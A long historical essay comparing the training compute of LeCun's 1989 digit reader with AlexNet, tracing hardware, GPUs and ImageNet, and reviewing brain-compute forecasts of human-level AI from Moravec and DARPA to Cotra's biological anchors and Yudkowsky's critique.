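According to Karpathy, one image takes about 64,000 multiply-and-adds on its way forward through the digit reader. Training took 167,693 presentations of an image, or 23 passes through the 7,291 digits. Each presentation costs about three times as much as the forward pass alone, because the backward pass needs two more multiply-and-adds for each connection. One carries the error down to the layer below, and the other finds the gradient of the weight. The total is

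64,000 × 3 × 167,693 ≈ 3.2 × 10^10 multiply-and-adds,

or about 6 × 10^10 FLOP. The true figure was somewhat higher, since LeCun's group used a more elaborate version of gradient descent than this count assumes.

AlexNet had 60 million weights, according to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The sizes of its layers imply about 720 million multiply-and-adds for one image, and training took roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million images. That gives

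720 million × 3 × 90 × 1.2 million ≈ 2.3 × 10^17 multiply-and-adds,

or 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the training of notable models, publishes the same estimate.

This count is consistent with the hardware used. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) puts the training time at five to six days on two graphics processors. Together those processors could perform at most about 3 × 10^12 FLOP a second. If the count is right, they ran at roughly a third of their maximum speed, which is plausible for real training.

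| | Digit reader, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9,760 | 60 million | 6,100 |
| Multiply-and-adds for one image, forward | 64,000 | 720 million | 11,000 |
| Training images | 7,291 | 1.2 million | 165 |
| Passes through the images | 23 | about 90 | 4 |
| Training compute in FLOP | 6 × 10^10 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 7 million |
| Training time | 3 days | 5–6 days | 2 |

The two training runs took similar amounts of time, so faster hardware accounts for nearly all of the seven-millionfold gap in computation. AlexNet's two processors ran about four million times as fast as LeCun's workstation.

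### AlexNet on a Cray

A workstation was far from the fastest machine of its day. The hardware table in the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report lists a Cray X-MP supercomputer at 50 million interconnects per second. At one multiply-and-add for each interconnect, AlexNet's training would have taken

2.3 × 10^17 ÷ (5 × 10^7) ≈ 4.7 × 10^9 seconds,

which is about 150 years. The same calculation for other machines in the table gives the following times.

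| Machine | Time to train AlexNet | Weights it could store |
|---|---|---|
| Sun 3 workstation | 30,000 years | 250,000 |
| Connection Machine CM-2 | 570 years | 64 million |
| Cray X-MP | 150 years | 2 million |
| MX-1/16 (projected) | 62 years | 50 million |

The Cray also had too little memory. It could store only one-thirtieth of AlexNet's weights, and training needs more space for the gradients and the output of every unit. A program could have moved weights to and from disk, but training would have been much slower. The Connection Machine had just enough memory for the weights and was about four times slower than the Cray.

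These times are probably too short, because they assume that the machines could train at their listed speeds. LeCun's Sun-4/260 took three days to do 3.2 × 10^10 multiply-and-adds, or about 124,000 a second, which is half the speed listed for the older Sun 3. The Cray in the table, however, had only one processor. Cray also sold a four-processor version, which would have cut the time to about 37 years if the processors had shared the work perfectly.

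The calculation is also based on the techniques of 2012. Hernandez and Brown found that later ideas cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, which would bring the Cray's time down to a little over three years. Someone in the late 1980s might therefore have come close to matching AlexNet if they had every idea known by 2019, a suitable set of photographs and sole use of a supercomputer. But nobody had the ideas or the photographs, or would have dedicated a Cray to an unproven method for three years.

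### Why more money would not have been enough

Training AlexNet in a week with 2012 techniques would have taken about 7,700 Crays working together perfectly. No budget would have covered that many, and the machines could not have worked together that way. The DARPA study concluded that the Cray could not be expanded for neural network work, that combining several massively parallel machines would add little speed or storage, and that programming even one of them for a neural network was very complex.

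*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains why ordinary processors were also a poor fit for neural networks. A central processing unit (CPU) carries out varied instructions one after another, fetching its data from memory through a single channel. This suits a payroll program, where each step depends on the last. A neural network layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiply-and-adds, most of which do not depend on one another. A CPU does them only a few at a time and may spend more time fetching the million weights than multiplying them.

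The obvious alternative was a machine with many processors. There was a well-known argument against this, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl had made in the 1960s. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence, then n processors speed up the whole job by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n).

With s at 5%, even the 65,536 processors of a Connection Machine give a speed-up of just under 20. In *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, a Web of Stories interview recorded in 2016, the machine's designer, Danny Hillis, recalled that people dismissed his project for years on these grounds. He said they wrongly assumed that the job stays the same size. People with a bigger machine give it a bigger problem, and the extra work is mostly the kind that processors can share. If the parallel part of the job grows a thousandfold while the sequential part stays the same, the possible speed-up rises from 20 to about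 14,700. Training a larger network on more images enlarges the job in this way.

Hillis was right about the architecture, but his Connection Machine was still much too slow for neural networks. In the interview he first said it was thousands of times too slow, then that he had been off "by a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". AlexNet's two graphics processors were about 38,000 times faster than a CM-2, based on the CM-2 speed listed in the DARPA study, which is within his range. His customers instead used the Connection Machine to look for oil and design aircraft. Thinking Machines, the company that built it, went bankrupt after DARPA's funding ran out.

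Hooker groups the Connection Machine with computers designed for logic programming, the style of the rival rule-based school, and calls them poorly suited to neural networks. But Hillis says neural networks were the machine's original purpose and its other uses came as a surprise. The DARPA panels also heard a talk in November 1987 on running backpropagation on it. The machine's main failing for this work was that it was too slow.

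### Chips built for neural networks

Several groups designed chips specifically for neural networks. Hooker considers an analog chip from 1991 and HipNet-1 from 1998 promising but short-lived. By her figures, a new chip now costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A custom chip was probably cheaper in 1990, but the number of transistors on an ordinary chip doubled about every two years, so a specialised design could lose much of its lead before it reached customers. Neural chips also lacked the millions of customers whose purchases could have paid for new versions and kept them ahead.

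Some of these chips had very high nominal speeds. At 25 billion interconnects per second, the Intel and Nestor chip that the Navy praised in 1995 would have done AlexNet's multiply-and-adds in about 108 days. But it only matched inputs to stored prototypes and could not have trained the network's 60 million weights by backpropagation. Interconnects per second is a poor guide to whether a machine can train a large network, because it leaves out memory, precision and the kinds of calculation the machine supports.

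In Hooker's terms, a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. She considers neural networks the clearest example of an idea that lost. By her account, most of the algorithms had existed for decades, and they took so long to succeed largely because the hardware was incompatible.

She makes a similar argument about software. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured the languages Lisp and Prolog, which suited logic, and people who wanted neural networks had to build their own tools. This can't have been very hard for a determined group. Karpathy notes that the 1989 digit reader ran on a simulator that Léon Bottou and LeCun had written in Lisp, and that its commands look much like those of modern neural network software. But the lack of ready-made tools probably kept out researchers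 with only a casual interest, who could otherwise have tried a network in an afternoon.

The hardware argument is stronger, but "incompatible" covers two problems. Designers arranged chips for sequential work, and any chip of 1989, however arranged, had few transistors. AlexNet's graphics processors, a model released in 2010, each had 512 small processing units. If transistor counts doubled every two years, a 1989 chip had about 1,400 times fewer transistors, enough for roughly a third of one such unit. Chips with cruder arithmetic could fit more units, as the Intel and Nestor chip shows, so better-funded specialised hardware might have brought the date forward by some years, though hardly to 1989.

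### Graphics processors

Video games created the market that neural chips lacked. A game has to calculate the colour of every pixel on the screen many times a second, and most pixels can be calculated separately, so a graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simple processors working in parallel. The sums entering the units of a neural network can be divided up in the same way, which makes GPUs good at training networks too.

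At first it was hard to use GPUs for anything but graphics, because programmers had to disguise their calculations as drawing. Some researchers still tried neural networks on them, and the earliest work that Hooker cites is from 2004. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers write ordinary short programs for GPUs. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped scientists would use it for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and was not thinking specifically about AI. Investors disliked the expense. According to Understanding AI, Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, and downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years.

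In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford moved the training of deep networks on unlabelled data to graphics processors. They wrote that existing methods were "too slow for large-scale applications" and forced researchers to use smaller models or fewer examples. Thompson and colleagues put the speed-up from graphics processors at 5 to 15 times initially and more than 35 times by 2012. Hinton's group used Nvidia chips for its speech network in 2009, and that year he told a conference of about a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards.

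Understanding AI says that the GPUs used for AlexNet trained networks hundreds of times faster than a CPU could. That figure may come from counting a GPU's 512 processing units. A CPU of 2012 had only a few cores, but each ran faster than a GPU's unit and could do several multiplications at once. A well-written CPU program would therefore narrow the difference, which makes the lower figure of 35 safer.

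A GPU is faster than a CPU only when it can do many calculations at once. When Karpathy ran the 1989 digit reader on an A100, a far more powerful GPU than AlexNet's, training was slower than on his laptop's CPU. The network was tiny and learned from one image at a time, so most of the GPU's processing units were idle. He estimated that processing all the images together would make training about 100 times faster than on the laptop. The advantage of GPUs therefore grew with the size of the network, and a researcher who tested one on a small network could easily have concluded that it was useless.

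### Plain backpropagation with more computing

In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland ran an experiment that nearly isolated the effect of computing power. They used a GPU to train plain networks with two to nine hidden layers on the MNIST digits. The networks used ordinary backpropagation and 1980s-style S-shaped units, without convolution, layer-by-layer pretraining or rectified linear units. A constant supply of distorted digits helped prevent overfitting. The best network, with five hidden layers, misclassified 0.35% of the test digits, a record at the time.

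The larger and deeper network made only five fewer errors in 10,000 than Simard and colleagues' convolutional network did in 2003. The better comparison is with their plain network, which had one hidden layer and got 0.7% wrong. The larger and deeper network halved that error rate without a new training method.

Vanishing gradients slow learning in the lower layers of a deep network but don't stop it, and a GPU let Cireşan's group train the network for long enough to overcome this. Computing power could therefore replace some of the techniques that researchers had been looking for since 1991. This approach may not have worked as well on photographs, because distorting a digit produces a realistic new example, while no simple distortion turns a photograph of one dog into a photograph of another.

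### How much the graphics chips contributed

AlexNet's processors were about four million times faster than LeCun's workstation. Using GPUs instead of CPUs accounted for a factor of 35, which is less than a quarter of the gain in orders of magnitude. The rest came mainly from general improvements in chips, which would have happened without video games.

Even so, a 35-fold advantage equals about ten years of progress at the rate Gundlach and colleagues give, a factor of 32 per decade. A group with AlexNet's budget and only CPUs would have had to wait until about 2022 for the same computing power. A richer group could have started sooner. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network on YouTube images, and it learned to recognise cats. Hooker reports that a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. By 2012, therefore, a large company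 could buy enough CPUs to do without GPUs, which no one could have done in 1989. GPUs mattered most to university groups, which were the ones still working on the method.

### From thousands of digits to millions of photographs

LeCun's group trained its network on 7,291 digits from ZIP codes on real envelopes. Post offices had to read these codes anyway, and each digit had only ten possible labels. No comparable source existed for photographs of everyday objects.

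Before she began ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li built Caltech 101 for her doctorate, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and checked the images herself over a few months. She found that her programs did better with more varied training data. After moving to Princeton in January 2007, she set out to cover every common kind of object. The vision scientist Irving Biederman estimated that an average person recognises about 30,000 kinds. Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 words, and kept about 22,000 nouns for things one can count, such as ambulance and zucchini.

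For each category, her team searched the web for candidate pictures, which people then had to check. She planned to hire Princeton undergraduates for this, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that even a streamlined process would take more than 18 years. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people anywhere could do small tasks for pay, and finished in two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set, making at least 42 million judgements, or about 58,000 a day.

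None of these tools existed in the 1980s. There was no web to search for pictures, most photographs were on paper or film, and there was no way to hire thousands of people for a few minutes each. If finding, scanning and filing one photograph took a minute, 14 million would have taken more than 100 person-years, not counting the time to check labels.

On the same assumption, scanning the contest's 1.2 million training images would have taken about ten person-years. That would have been expensive, but DARPA could have paid for it out of the $33 million it announced in 1988. Someone might therefore have been able to collect AlexNet's training set in the 1980s, but probably nobody had a reason to. At one byte per colour value, the images would have filled about 236 gigabytes, while LeCun's training digits fit in less than two megabytes. Even a four-processor Cray would have needed decades to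 train a network of AlexNet's size on the photographs. The shortage of data was therefore partly a result of the shortage of computing.

Even in 2007, when computers were much faster, colleagues doubted that algorithms would benefit from so many pictures, and a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea too far. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said later. Their scepticism was reasonable for the methods popular at the time, because with hand-designed features, more photographs soon stop helping. Thompson and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation in which only 10 of 1,000 possible inputs affected the answer. A model restricted to the right 10 inputs needed 15 examples to reach a certain accuracy. A flexible model that considered all 1,000 inputs needed 1,500 examples, or 175 with a technique that discouraged it from using too many inputs. An expert's model with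 one wrong input learned quickly at first but then stopped improving, and the flexible model eventually overtook it.

The data gap is smaller when measured in examples per category. LeCun's group had about 730 images of each digit, and the ImageNet contest provided about 1,200 of each kind of object. Caltech 101 had about 90 per category. ImageNet's advantage came from its many categories. A network's lower layers learn edges and textures that occur in all of them, so images from one category also help the network recognise objects in the others.

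The computing power needed for training also grows faster than the dataset. Thompson and colleagues argue that the number of weights has to grow with the number of examples, and that the computing power needed depends on the product of the two. Ten times as many images then require at least 100 times as much computing power. A researcher given ImageNet in 1995 could have trained a network on only a small fraction of it.

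### The contests of 2010 to 2012

Li presented ImageNet in 2009 at the main computer vision conference, which accepted it as a poster instead of a talk. To attract attention, her team organised a yearly contest on a smaller set of 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test image, and its answer counted as correct if any guess was right.

Eleven teams entered the ImageNet contest in 2010. The winner used support vector machines, and Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, thought it only slightly better than existing work. Fewer teams entered in 2011, and the winner, which also used support vector machines, improved only a little on the 2010 result. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for the algorithms. If the contest had ended there, its results would have looked like evidence that data made little difference.

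In 2012 Krizhevsky and Sutskever, two of Hinton's students, entered AlexNet in the ImageNet competition. Hinton's January 2015 slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, list the error rates of the leading teams.

| Team | Error rate with five guesses |
|---|---|
| University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% |
| University of Tokyo | 26.1% |
| University of Oxford | 26.9% |
| INRIA and Xerox | 27.0% |
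| University of Amsterdam | 29.5% |

AlexNet is almost ten points ahead of the best of the other four teams, which are within 3.4 points of one another. Hinton describes the rival systems as complicated, with several hand-designed stages and only a few settings tuned on data. AlexNet learned all its stages from the images.

One group now had all the missing inputs. ImageNet had supplied the images three years earlier, CUDA was six years old, and the group had rectified linear units and dropout. The 2010 and 2011 entries used the same images without a large neural network and gained little. LeCun, whose own networks had failed on larger pictures in the 1990s, stood up after Krizhevsky's talk in Florence and called the result a turning point in the history of computer vision.

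Without the graphics chips, AlexNet might have won only narrowly. Thompson and colleagues fitted a curve to later ImageNet networks and found that the error rate fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.11. On that curve, 35 times less compute would have raised AlexNet's error by about half, from 16.4% to about 24%, only two points better than Tokyo's. This estimate is rough at best, because the curve comes from later networks and compute explained only 43% of the variation in their results. But it suggests how slow progress in computing can look like a sudden breakthrough, because a network that narrowly lost to hand-designed systems would have attracted little notice, and a few years of faster chips could then make it a clear winner.

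Other groups were close behind or slightly ahead on different tasks. A VentureBeat article for AlexNet's tenth anniversary notes that Cireşan and colleagues beat the best results on several other image collections at a conference in 2012. When several groups succeed at about the same time, the timing probably owes more to their shared tools than to one group's insight. Hinton told VentureBeat that nearly all computer vision research had switched to neural networks by 2013. As recently as 2007, he said, people had not considered it appropriate for a conference to accept two papers on deep learning.

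### Hinton's diagnosis

Hinton has published at least two lists of what went wrong with backpropagation. The first is in the slides of a 2012 online course by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*. They contrast the popular explanation of its failure in the 1990s with what they call the real reasons. The popular explanation was that backpropagation could not make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks, and that support vector machines worked better and needed less expertise. The real reasons they give are:

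- computers were thousands of times too slow;
- labelled datasets were hundreds of times too small;
- deep networks were too small, and their starting weights were not sensible.

In his 2015 slides, Hinton gave larger figures for the shortfall in 1986, writing that computers were millions of times too slow and datasets thousands of times too small. He also wrote that researchers "initialized the weights in a stupid way" and used the wrong type of non-linearity, meaning sigmoid units instead of rectified linear ones.

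The digit reader and AlexNet differ by a factor of seven million in computing, which supports the later list. On data, the factor is 165 for the contest's training images and about 1,900 for the whole of ImageNet, so either list could be right. The lists differ partly because they start from different dates, and computers improved between 1986 and the 1990s. At 32 times per decade, that improvement explains a factor of perhaps 30, but Hinton's estimate for computers rose about a thousandfold. His standard for success had probably risen too, since by 2015 he was also describing networks that translated sentences and wrote captions for pictures. Estimates of how far short the computers of 1986 fell depend on the later achievement used for comparison, and are larger for more ambitious ones.

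Hinton also had a stake in the explanation. He had spent his career defending neural networks, and it suits a method's defenders to blame its failure on poor equipment. But his claim rests on operation counts that anyone can repeat, and an independent check supports it. He does not quantify the last two items, the starting weights and the type of unit. Cireşan's results on digits suggest that researchers could sometimes make up for the old type of unit with more computing, but the five-layer sigmoid network that Glorot and Bengio trained never recovered within their experiment.

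In the lecture that accompanies the 2012 slides, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton says that he, Rumelhart and Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, found that it did not work very well and dropped it. He returned to it in 1985 and found that it worked pretty well. If the people who had worked out the method misjudged it after a first trial, outsiders had little chance of judging how it would do on large problems.

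Hinton's lecture ends with a bet from 1995. Larry Jackel, who led a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 there would be a theory of why large networks trained by backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the co-inventor of support vector machines, bet against him, and also bet that nobody would be using such networks by 2005. Hinton says both men were wrong because the obstacle was the limited size of computers and datasets at the time, not a lack of theory. As he describes it, the bet's terms did not mention the growth of either.

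## Whether hardware trends could have given the date in 1988

The growth in computing power that Jackel and Vapnik left out of their bet had followed a fairly steady trend for decades, and anyone could have looked it up in 1988. Several people had also published estimates of how much computing a human brain does. Extending the trend to those estimates gives a date when machines would match the brain's computing power, and a few people published such dates.

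### Extrapolating the 1988 chart

The chart in the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report put the simulators of the day at about 10^7 interconnects per second and the human brain at 10^16. The gap is a factor of 10^9, or about 30 doublings, so the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

| Time for speed to double | Human figure reached |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 2018 |
| 18 months | 2033 |
| 24 months | 2048 |

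The middle rate had good published support. In *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, Waltz (1988) wrote that the cost of computer memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, which is a halving every 18 months. He expected the cost of parallel computing to fall as fast, because manufacturers would mass-produce the processors as they did memory chips. At five years per factor of ten, nine factors of ten take 45 years, which gives 2033 when counted from 1988.

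The DARPA panels projected far faster hardware growth, a 100,000-fold gain in five or six years. That means a doubling about every four months, and at that pace machines would have passed the human figure before 2000.

A few years later, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar mistake about the rate of hardware growth. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he argued that chips double both their number of elements and the speed of each element every 18 months, so a neural computer becomes four times as powerful in that time. On this reasoning, a personal neural computer would reach 2 × 10^16 connections per second in 2012. The two graphics processors that trained AlexNet that year could do about 1.5 × 10^12 multiply-and-adds per second, so his forecast was too high by a factor of roughly 13,000. His estimate of the brain's speed was close to DARPA's, but the forecast missed because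 the error in his growth rate compounded over twenty years.

Even with the right rate of hardware improvement, the extrapolation rests on three assumptions. The estimate of the brain's speed has to be correct. The buyer has to spend about what a research group spent on a simulator in 1988, since a buyer with more money could get a machine that fast sooner. And a machine as fast as a brain has to be intelligent, or become so soon after someone builds it.

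### Other counts of the brain's operations

The estimate of the human brain's computing power was very uncertain. Schwartz (1988), in *The New Connectionism*, started from 100 billion neurons with about 10,000 inputs each. He assumed that 100 times a second, each neuron combines its inputs with some 40,000 bytes describing the state of its connections. That is very roughly 10 million operations a second per neuron, or 10^18 for the whole brain.

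Schwartz, a computer scientist at New York University, thought his estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 100. He added that far less computing might be enough if someone discovered what the brain's activity meant logically, because a program could then produce the same results without imitating every neuron. He gave no date for intelligent machines, but he predicted that the largest supercomputers would probably not exceed 10^12 operations a second within a decade. The fastest machines had reached about that speed by 1998.

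The roboticist Hans Moravec, at Carnegie Mellon University, got a much lower figure by a different route. He chose a part of the nervous system whose job engineers already knew how to program, the retina, and asked how much computing the program needed. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the steps:

1. The retina's output fibres report about a million edges and movements in an image.
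2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one of them.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by neuron count instead of volume and got 10^13. His essay *The Universal Robot* equates that figure with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers.

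Moravec's approach avoids guessing which details of a neuron matter because it compares results. Its weak point is the last step, scaling from the retina to the whole brain. The retina is unusually well understood, but nobody knew whether the tissue behind memory or planning does the same amount of useful work per cubic centimetre. Moravec offered chess as a check. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions a second, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But only the match itself suggests a thirtieth rather than a third or a thousandth, so the check adds little.

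Other experts disagreed by orders of magnitude. Sejnowski and Churchland (1993), in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience*, estimated that a bee's brain performs about 10^13 operations a second, an estimate they called conservative. Moravec had given the same figure for a human brain in 1988. A human brain has roughly 100,000 times as many neurons as a bee's, so scaling up their estimate gives about 10^18 for a human brain, as Schwartz had found.

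The table shows how these differences change the date. Each interconnect counts as two operations. The third column starts with the speed of a 1988 simulator and doubles it every 18 months. The last column uses the Top500 list, which has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by their speed on a standard calculation.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Research machine, 18-month doubling | Fastest supercomputer |
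|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | 2016 | 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2021 | 2005 |
| DARPA study | 2 × 10^16 | 2033 | 2013 |
| Schwartz | 10^18 | 2041 | 2022 |

The brain estimates and doubling times available in 1988 gave dates from 2007 (Moravec's lower figure, doubling every year) to 2059 (Schwartz's figure, doubling every two years). Anyone who published a single year from these data was choosing from a 52-year range.

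### What Moravec predicted, and when

Moravec had been making forecasts of this kind since the early 1970s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), he recalls that his first estimate for the brain was 10^12 operations a second. AI researchers then had about 10^6, so colleagues found the figure horribly pessimistic. In 1974 he thought that a programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could close the gap in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. Later in the decade, in the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, he still thought ten years might be enough and expected human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade", but no Apollo-scale programme followed.

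*Mind Children* predicted that a machine performing 10^13 operations a second would be available before 2010 as a $10 million supercomputer and in 2030 as a $1,000 personal computer. The twenty-year gap is what one would expect, since the personal computer costs one ten-thousandth as much and a factor of 10,000 takes about 13 doublings. According to a Social Science Research Council description of the book, Moravec also expected machines to match humans within forty years, or by about 2028, in perceiving and acting as well as reasoning.

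The hardware arrived earlier than Moravec predicted. Several supercomputers passed 10^13 operations per second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2017 Nvidia sold a graphics card with a nominal speed above 10^13 for $699, thirteen years before Moravec's date for the personal computer. His 1998 paper raised the requirement to 10^14 and predicted that home computers would reach it before 2030. A $2,000 graphics card did so in 2025, at least for the simple parallel arithmetic that such cards do well.

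AI in those years was far below human level. By Moravec's 1988 estimate, the 2004 supercomputer was as powerful as a human brain, but nobody used it to build a mind. That same year, a company he had helped found was building self-navigating vehicles whose computers performed about 10^9 operations a second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. By 2010, when support vector machines won the first ImageNet contest, supercomputers were already more than a hundred times faster than his estimate for the brain.

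Moravec attributed part of this gap to the computers AI researchers used. He found that these stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general improved a hundred-thousandfold. The researchers' budgets shrank and more groups shared the money, so the gains went into cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998.

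If he was right, a chart of the best available hardware is misleading, because AI depends on the hardware that people will devote to it. In a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, we don't fire most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. The answer affected the forecast, since Moravec's two budgets gave dates twenty years apart.

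### Running a network and training it

All these estimates are for the computing needed to *run* a brain. A neural network with that much computing power would still need training to learn what a brain knows. The DARPA panels had admitted that they knew too little about how long training would take for large problems, so the extrapolation from their chart leaves out training time, which nobody knew.

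In 1988, the Connection Machine in DARPA's table, running at its listed speed, could have labelled a photograph with the finished AlexNet in 55 seconds, but training AlexNet on the same machine would have taken about 570 years. A forecaster who knew exactly how much computing object recognition takes, and who reasoned as the brain forecasters did, would have expected it in 1988, 24 years too early.

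Moravec's 1998 paper had a second line of evidence with the same limitation. It drew on thirty years of robot vision to list what programs could do at each computer speed: follow a white line at 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), follow a road at 100, and find three-dimensional objects in clutter at 10,000. This is better evidence than a count of neurons because it comes from working programs. The last figure is close to what AlexNet needs to label ten photographs a second, about 14,000 million operations per second, although the tasks are different. But the list gives only the computing speed needed to run a finished program and leaves out the computation needed to produce it.

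He did consider training, noting that programs increasingly learned from examples as they grew. He suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own computer, then copy the result into every robot. He did not say how many examples a human-like robot would need or how long the supercomputer would have to run. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) also used estimates of the brain's processing power, and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century.

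### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to supply the missing figure in a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

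She took the brain's speed to be about 10^15 FLOP a second, between Moravec's later figure and DARPA's. Biology then suggests two extreme answers for the cost of training:

- **A human lifetime.** A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 30 years, to become a capable adult. Multiplying by 10^15 gives 10^24 FLOP.
- **Evolution.** A child is born with a brain that natural selection has already shaped. Counting the computation in all the nervous systems that have ever existed gives about 10^41 FLOP.

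Most of her weight went to estimates between these extremes, which used biology only for the size of the network. For these the training cost is

C = F × H × D

where F is the computation the network does for each second of experience, H is the number of seconds of experience needed to learn whether it did well, and D is the number of training examples. F came from the brain, with an allowance for artificial networks being less efficient. D came from experiments with neural networks, which suggested that the number of examples grows with roughly the 0.8 power of the number of weights. H was the great unknown. A network that predicts the next word gets a result almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait months. Going from one second to twelve days multiplies the cost a millionfold, so Cotra used three versions, with H ranging from seconds to years. A sixth estimate was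 based on the size of the human genome.

She turned the resulting distribution into dates by assuming that computing would get cheaper, that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the largest training budgets would grow to about 1% of a large country's economic output. Her median was about 2052. In August 2022 she moved it to 2040, partly because she now thought AI could be transformative by automating AI research, which may not require training on long tasks.

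This improved on the forecasts of 1988. Cotra separated training from running, replaced a fixed budget with a forecast of spending, and gave a probability for each year. But her two extremes are 17 orders of magnitude apart, and developers have already passed the lower one, the human lifetime figure. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times as much, yet GPT-4 did not transform the world on that scale. Either networks learn much less efficiently than children or the lifetime figure leaves out what evolution contributed.

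### Do the anchors constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in his December 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is specific to its design, which evolution produced under its own constraints. Because engineers will build AI on a different design, he saw no reason to expect the two to use similar amounts. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

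He thought the requirement depended on the algorithms people know, so it would fall whenever someone had a better idea. Cotra had modeled algorithmic progress as a smooth trend within the current approach, but he thought whatever finally worked would probably not be a refinement of that approach. He inferred that AI would probably come before her median. AI researchers had argued over something similar in the 1970s, when John McCarthy told Moravec's generation that existing computers were fast enough and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

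Yudkowsky cited Moravec as an earlier failure, reading him as having predicted human-level AI for 2010. Readers objected that *Mind Children* gave 2010 only as the date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer, and put human equivalence about forty years after the book's publication in 1988. They seem to be right about the text. A forecast of 2028 hasn't failed yet, which weakens the claim in the title of Yudkowsky's essay that the trick never works.

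Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, replied the same month. He agreed that transformative AI might come by some cheaper route, and thought the report was most useful as a loose upper limit on the date. If training a very large network by known methods would be enough, then AI should not arrive much later than the date when that becomes affordable, whatever else people discover. This answers only part of the objection, because it leaves the report as a reason not to expect very late dates, but little reason to think that AI will *not* come soon.

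The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in February 2022 in *Biological Anchors: A Trick That Might Or Might Not Work* and left it open. He discussed a better argument for anchors than the one Yudkowsky mocked, which is that when engineers build something nature also built, such as a camera or a solar panel, the two are often within a few orders of magnitude in efficiency. If thinking is similar, the brain's figure narrows the range even though the designs differ. The range is still wide for a forecast, since three orders of magnitude take 15 years at Waltz's rate.

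The record of neural networks since 2012 supports Yudkowsky on one point. The compute requirement fell much faster than Cotra assumed, and she could not have learned this from any fact about brains. Ho and colleagues' estimate of a 22,000-fold reduction for language models between 2012 and 2023 implies that the requirement halved about every nine months, and even Gundlach and colleagues' lower figure implies a halving in less than a year. Cotra's assumption would have given a factor of only 13 to 45 over the same period.

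The record contradicts him on another point. The gains came within neural networks trained by backpropagation, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of them appear only in very large training runs. Nobody has found a design that matches the abilities of current systems on 1988 hardware. An estimate of the computing needed was therefore useful, as long as its user remembered that the amount needed would fall.

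### Sound reasons or luck

The hardware forecasts themselves were good because Schwartz and Moravec extended a trend that had lasted for decades and had a plausible cause, which was that sales of each generation of chips paid for the next. When they were wrong, they mostly underestimated progress.

The dates forecast for human-level AI are harder to give credit for. Moravec's date of 2028 and the date of 2033 that follows from DARPA's chart and Waltz's rate no longer look absurd, as they did to many AI researchers in the 1990s, but neither year has come yet. If either date turns out to be right, it will be partly because errors cancelled out.

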